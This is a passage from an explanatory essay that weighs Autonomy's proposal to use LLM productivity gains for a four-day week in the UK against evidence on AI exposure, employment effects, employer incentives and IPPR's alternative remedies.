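For its 2025 index, Autonomy used a different source: 30 million job adverts, which its Data Unit tagged with LLMs on the Isambard supercomputer. Adverts describe British jobs in employers' own words, so two payroll jobs in different towns could get different scores, which the 2023 method doesn't allow. But adverts overrepresent jobs with high staff turnover, and they list duties without the hours each one takes.

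The tagging raises the problem that Henseke and colleagues found, since a different LLM might tag the same adverts differently. Autonomy lists no public web address for the index, so outsiders can't check which model Autonomy used or whether a second model gave the same tags.

Even with a perfect set of tags, an analyst would still have to convert exposure into hours saved. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study that measures how much AI models raise productivity on common tasks, using a sample meant to represent the UK workforce. With measured savings for each kind of task, an analyst could estimate the hours saved in each occupation instead of spreading one bank's forecast across the whole economy.

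## The case for a four-day week and who would gain from it

Garcia and colleagues recommend that public and private employers adopt LLMs and use the gains to shorten hours without cutting pay. They don't expect this to happen by itself. Computer Weekly reports that they call for concerted political action, including an industrial strategy with incentives and regulations for private firms, and giving workers a say in how employers use the tools.

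Autonomy's most specific proposal is for "automation hubs" based on agreements between unions and industry. The hubs would help employers adopt LLMs in ways that shorten working hours, with financial incentives for sectors that have invested little. Each sector could have its own branch, perhaps in each local authority, with experts on the sector's work and the AI tools that suit it.

The argument runs as follows:

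1. LLMs let people produce more in each hour.
2. Employers can pass this gain to workers as free time.
3. Doing so spreads the benefit of AI and helps to avoid mass unemployment.

Stronge calls a shorter week "the most tangible way" to make sure that workers, and not only companies, gain from AI, and says that fair use of AI should lead to four-day weeks "for all". But Autonomy estimates that only 28% of workers could reach a four-day week by 2033, and that about one in eight could not cut their hours by even a tenth.

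### How large the gains are so far

Stronge expected the big gains to come once LLMs were as common as email. By mid-2024, about one in four UK workers used AI tools, and two in five workers in graduate jobs did, according to *How exposed are graduate jobs to AI & can employers respond?* (Henseke, 2025). *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026), a study for the Greater London Authority, cites a survey from late 2025 in which 64% of Londoners used generative AI for work but only 10% used it every day.

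Measured productivity gains from AI are still small. In *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, Serôdio cites a study of about 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%. With that gain, someone on 40 hours could do the same work in about 38 and a half, which saves far less than a full day. However, models have improved a great deal since the period such studies cover.

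### Whether employers would give the gain as time

Suppose an employer has ten payroll clerks on £30,000 each, and LLMs raise their productivity by 25%, enough for a four-day week. If the amount of payroll work stays the same, the employer can cut two posts and save £60,000 a year. Moving all ten clerks to four days on full pay saves nothing on wages, because the clerks receive the whole gain as a 25% rise in hourly pay. The employer could also split the gain by cutting one post and moving the other nine clerks to a week of roughly four and a half days.

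Autonomy replies that employers benefit too, because staff are healthier and stay longer. To match the saving from job cuts, these benefits would have to be worth £6,000 a year per clerk, a fifth of salary. Employers may also benefit during the changeover, because clerks who expect a day off have more reason to help a new system work than those who expect redundancy. According to ITPro, Garcia and colleagues note that fear of job cuts makes employees hesitant about AI.

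The main British evidence on such benefits comes from a trial that Autonomy helped to run and reported in *The UK's four-day week pilot*. The trial ran from June to December 2022 and covered 61 companies and about 2,900 workers. The companies had two months of workshops, coaching and mentoring beforehand. At the end, 92% of the companies were continuing with the four-day week and 30% had made it permanent, according to *The results are in* (2023), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Employees reported less burnout, anxiety and fatigue.

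The trial was nearly over when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it did not test AI. Earthly, a London climate company that adopted the four-day week after its own pilot, told Prakash that it had worked this way for over a year before using AI. Some firms can evidently operate on a four-day week without LLMs, which supports Autonomy's general case for shorter hours. But this doesn't show that firms with large gains from LLMs will use them to give workers more free time. The trial companies also volunteered, and they employed about one worker for every 3,000 of the 8.8 million in Autonomy's estimate.

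Some four-day weeks have worked out less well. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) describes a company that dropped its four-day mandate after burnout and secret work on Fridays. Some employees had made up for the free day by working longer from Monday to Thursday, not by becoming more productive. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that 2.7 million UK workers, almost 11%, say they work a four-day week, but some of them may also be fitting five days' hours into four.

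Productivity gains have only partly turned into free time in the past. Carl Benedikt Frey, the Oxford researcher behind the 2013 automation estimates, told Prakash that working weeks in some American industries fell from over 70 hours to 40 as productivity rose. People could have taken more of the gain as leisure, but they kept working, perhaps because they preferred higher incomes. Frey thinks the choice depends on institutions as well as preferences. Autonomy blames economic inequality for the lack of extra leisure in recent decades, which helps explain why it wants unions involved.

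Competition makes it harder for an employer to shorten hours alone. If rivals use LLMs to cut prices, a firm that has used its gains to shorten hours may lose customers. A sector-wide agreement or a law would reduce this risk, though neither would protect a firm from competitors abroad. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano want AI gains to help bring about a 32-hour week with no cut in weekly pay or benefits, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*.

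### The earlier plan for Wales

Autonomy proposed a four-day week for the public sector before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, Calvert Jump and colleagues estimated that introducing it in the Welsh public sector would create 37,859 jobs, 26,951 of them full-time, and cost around £1 billion. This cost was equivalent to 10.5% of the sector's salary bill and 2.5% of public spending in Wales. They recommended starting with a trial and using public contracts to encourage private firms to follow.

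The cost works out at about £26,400 per job, so it is probably mostly pay for the new staff, who would cover the hours that existing public service staff no longer worked. In the 2023 plan, LLMs cover those hours instead, which would save much of the £1 billion but also eliminate many of the new jobs.

Calvert Jump and colleagues also presented the shorter week as a way to adapt to automation by sharing the remaining work among more people. They acknowledged that no empirical study had looked at how a shorter-week trial fits with the introduction of automation. Their closest evidence came from short-time working schemes, such as Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, which helped preserve jobs in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. But governments subsidised those schemes to get employers through a temporary slump. If LLMs permanently reduced the need for payroll clerks, a shorter week on full pay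 would need either a permanent subsidy or gains large enough to cover the wages.

### What has happened to exposed jobs

A shorter week can only prevent mass unemployment if LLMs would otherwise cause it, and the UK evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, used millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025 to compare firms and occupations with high and low exposure before and after ChatGPT's release. Highly exposed firms reduced employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%, according to PoliticsHome. Given the method, these are most likely falls relative to less exposed firms.

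Klein Teeselink told Singh (2026), in the interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that most of the effect was in high-wage industries and occupations, and that exposure made little difference in low-wage ones.

Serôdio found the opposite pattern in ONS survey data up to March 2026. Employment in the most exposed occupations had grown since ChatGPT's release, while in the least exposed it was 2% to 4% below its 2021 level. Most of the fall was in building trades, machine operation, warehousing and delivery. Serôdio does not attribute the growth to AI, because the exposed occupations were already growing faster before ChatGPT. Serôdio attributes much of the decline in physical work to planning constraints and high costs.

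Both results could be right, because exposed firms can hire fewer juniors while other employers hire more people in the same occupations, and because total employment changes more slowly than hiring. However, Klein Teeselink found that the high- and low-exposure groups had followed similar paths before ChatGPT, while Serôdio found that they had not. Any estimate of AI's effect depends on which finding is correct.

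Hiring may also have slowed for other reasons. Bank Underground cites increases in the National Living Wage, changes to employers' National Insurance, and remote working, which makes junior staff more expensive to train. Klein Teeselink suspects that some firms are holding back on hiring because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years, rather than because they have automated the work.

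In a March 2026 ONS survey cited by Dwan-O'Reilly, only about 5% of UK businesses using AI had reduced headcount because of it, while 51% reported no net change. In a separate survey, 17% of employers expected AI to shrink their workforce during 2026. The UK government concluded in January 2026 that the evidence was not yet clear enough to answer many of the most important policy questions.

Job losses also depend on how much more people buy when prices fall. Klein Teeselink gives the example of a researcher who sells ten pieces of work a year at $10,000 each. If AI halves the time each one takes, competition will probably halve the price, and the researcher must then sell 20 to earn the same. If demand more than doubles, there is work for more researchers than before. The car industry grew this way after assembly lines made cars affordable.

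Where demand grows that much, nobody needs a shorter week to save jobs, and employers will want more hours from their staff. Autonomy's argument about unemployment is strongest for work like payroll, because a company with 500 employees needs 500 payslips a month however cheap they become.

Keeping pay the same may be difficult too. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey found early evidence that pay depends on which tasks AI can do. Checking unusual payments takes experience, so if an LLM takes over that task, more people can do the rest of the clerk's job, which puts downward pressure on pay. If it takes over data entry instead, the remaining work is harder on average and pay tends to rise.

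### Who would get the shorter week

For the London study, Dwan-O'Reilly used scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, that rate how far generative AI could automate the tasks in each occupation. At least 46% of people working in London, almost 2.4 million, are in exposed occupations, compared with 38% across the UK. The study divides London's workers like this:

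| Exposure | Share of workers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4: high across most tasks | 6% | Clerical workers, book-keepers |
| Level 3: significant but uneven | 14% | Accountants, software developers |
| Level 2: moderate and uneven | 19% | Management consultants, marketing professionals |
| Level 1: low overall, high for some tasks | 7% | Sales assistants, laboratory technicians |
| Limited | 54% | Care workers, carpenters, primary school teachers |

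These figures are hard to reconcile with Autonomy's estimate that 88% of British workers could cut their hours by a tenth. If only 38% are in exposed occupations, about half of all workers would have to save that much time in jobs with limited exposure. The ILO scores are fairly conservative, and a care worker could save some time on records. But a tenth of a 40-hour week is four hours, which is a lot to save on paperwork in a job that is mostly helping people wash, dress and eat.

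The places with most to gain are mostly prosperous. After London, the most exposed regions are the South East and the East of England, and Autonomy's own list includes Wokingham and Elmbridge. Within London, many workers around the 70th to 90th percentiles of earnings are in Levels 2 and 3, where Dwan-O'Reilly expects AI to change jobs more often than replace them. Level 4 jobs are mainly administrative and tend to fall between the 10th and 30th percentiles. LLMs could save these lower-paid workers the most time, but their employers also have the most scope to cut jobs.

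Women and men in London have similar exposure overall, but 8% of women work in Level 4 jobs, the most exposed group, compared with 4% of men. Women hold almost 60% of these jobs and 45% of all jobs in London. Care workers, most of whom are women, have limited exposure to generative AI. Autonomy put them in JARI's High Risk group for Covid-19. If hours in each occupation fall only as far as its own gains from LLMs allow, many of the low-paid women whom Autonomy highlighted in 2020 will see little or no reduction in their hours.

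Young people could also miss out. About 52% of London workers aged 16 to 29 are in exposed occupations, compared with 39% of those aged 50 and over. If firms respond to LLMs by hiring fewer juniors, a four-day week for existing staff won't help the graduates they don't hire.

In the Workforce Partnership Council's *The 4-day week* (2024), a working group of Welsh officials, public employers and unions found clear benefits but warned of a two-tier workforce, in which office staff might get a shorter week while front-line staff, particularly in round-the-clock services, did not. One member said their organisation would need 179 extra full-time posts to maintain its services. The working group listed extra posts as a financial risk, whereas Autonomy's 2022 report had counted them as a benefit.

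The group also feared that staff would squeeze the same work into fewer hours or put in undeclared hours. It advised against imposing a pilot from above and recommended finding employers willing to try one. It thought employers could manage the risks with proper planning and full consultation.

Someone would still have to pay for the extra front-line staff. A hospital could use the money LLMs save in its offices to hire more nurses, so that ward staff also work shorter weeks. The office staff would then have to give up some of the time LLMs save them, and Autonomy's estimate does not account for this sharing between occupations.

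### IPPR's remedies

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), another British think tank, has similar worries about AI but proposes different policies. IPPR's *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024) assesses whether AI could help a person do each of 22,000 tasks 50% faster. Existing generative AI could do this for 11% of the tasks, rising to 59% if companies connect it to their other systems. IPPR considers back-office, entry-level and part-time jobs most at risk at first, and expects women to be among the most affected.

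IPPR modelled three outcomes for the deeper use of AI:

| Scenario | Jobs lost | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | 7.9 million | None |
| Central | 4.4 million | 6.3% |
| Full augmentation | None | 13% |

The 8 million in the title is therefore the worst case, not a forecast. IPPR recommends steering employers towards augmentation with tax incentives or subsidies, and with rules that keep humans responsible for key decisions in areas such as health. It also wants support for green jobs, which are less exposed, and suggests that workers freed by AI could move into social care and mental health services.

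Subsidies would address the choice between keeping and cutting staff more directly than Autonomy's appeal to employers does. But they could be hard to enforce, because a firm could claim one for giving its payroll clerks better tools and then not replace those who retire.

IPPR treats the benefit of AI mainly as extra output, whereas Autonomy treats it as free time, and the same gain can't be used for both. If people in IPPR's best case, full augmentation, work the same hours as now and produce 13% more, they could instead keep output at its current level and work 11.5% less, or about 4.6 hours off a 40-hour week. So even in that case the average worker would gain only about half a day a week, and there would be no extra output to fund higher pay or public services.

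IPPR's 2026 proposals are closer to Autonomy's. IPPR now wants a legal duty on employers to consult workers and unions about how the employers use AI, and a levy to fund retraining and representation. It also proposes a system of "portable benefits", according to Lewis Silkin's *Strike while the AI is hot* (2026). A duty to consult would let payroll clerks ask for a shorter week before their employer decided what to do with the time saved by AI, though the employer could still refuse.
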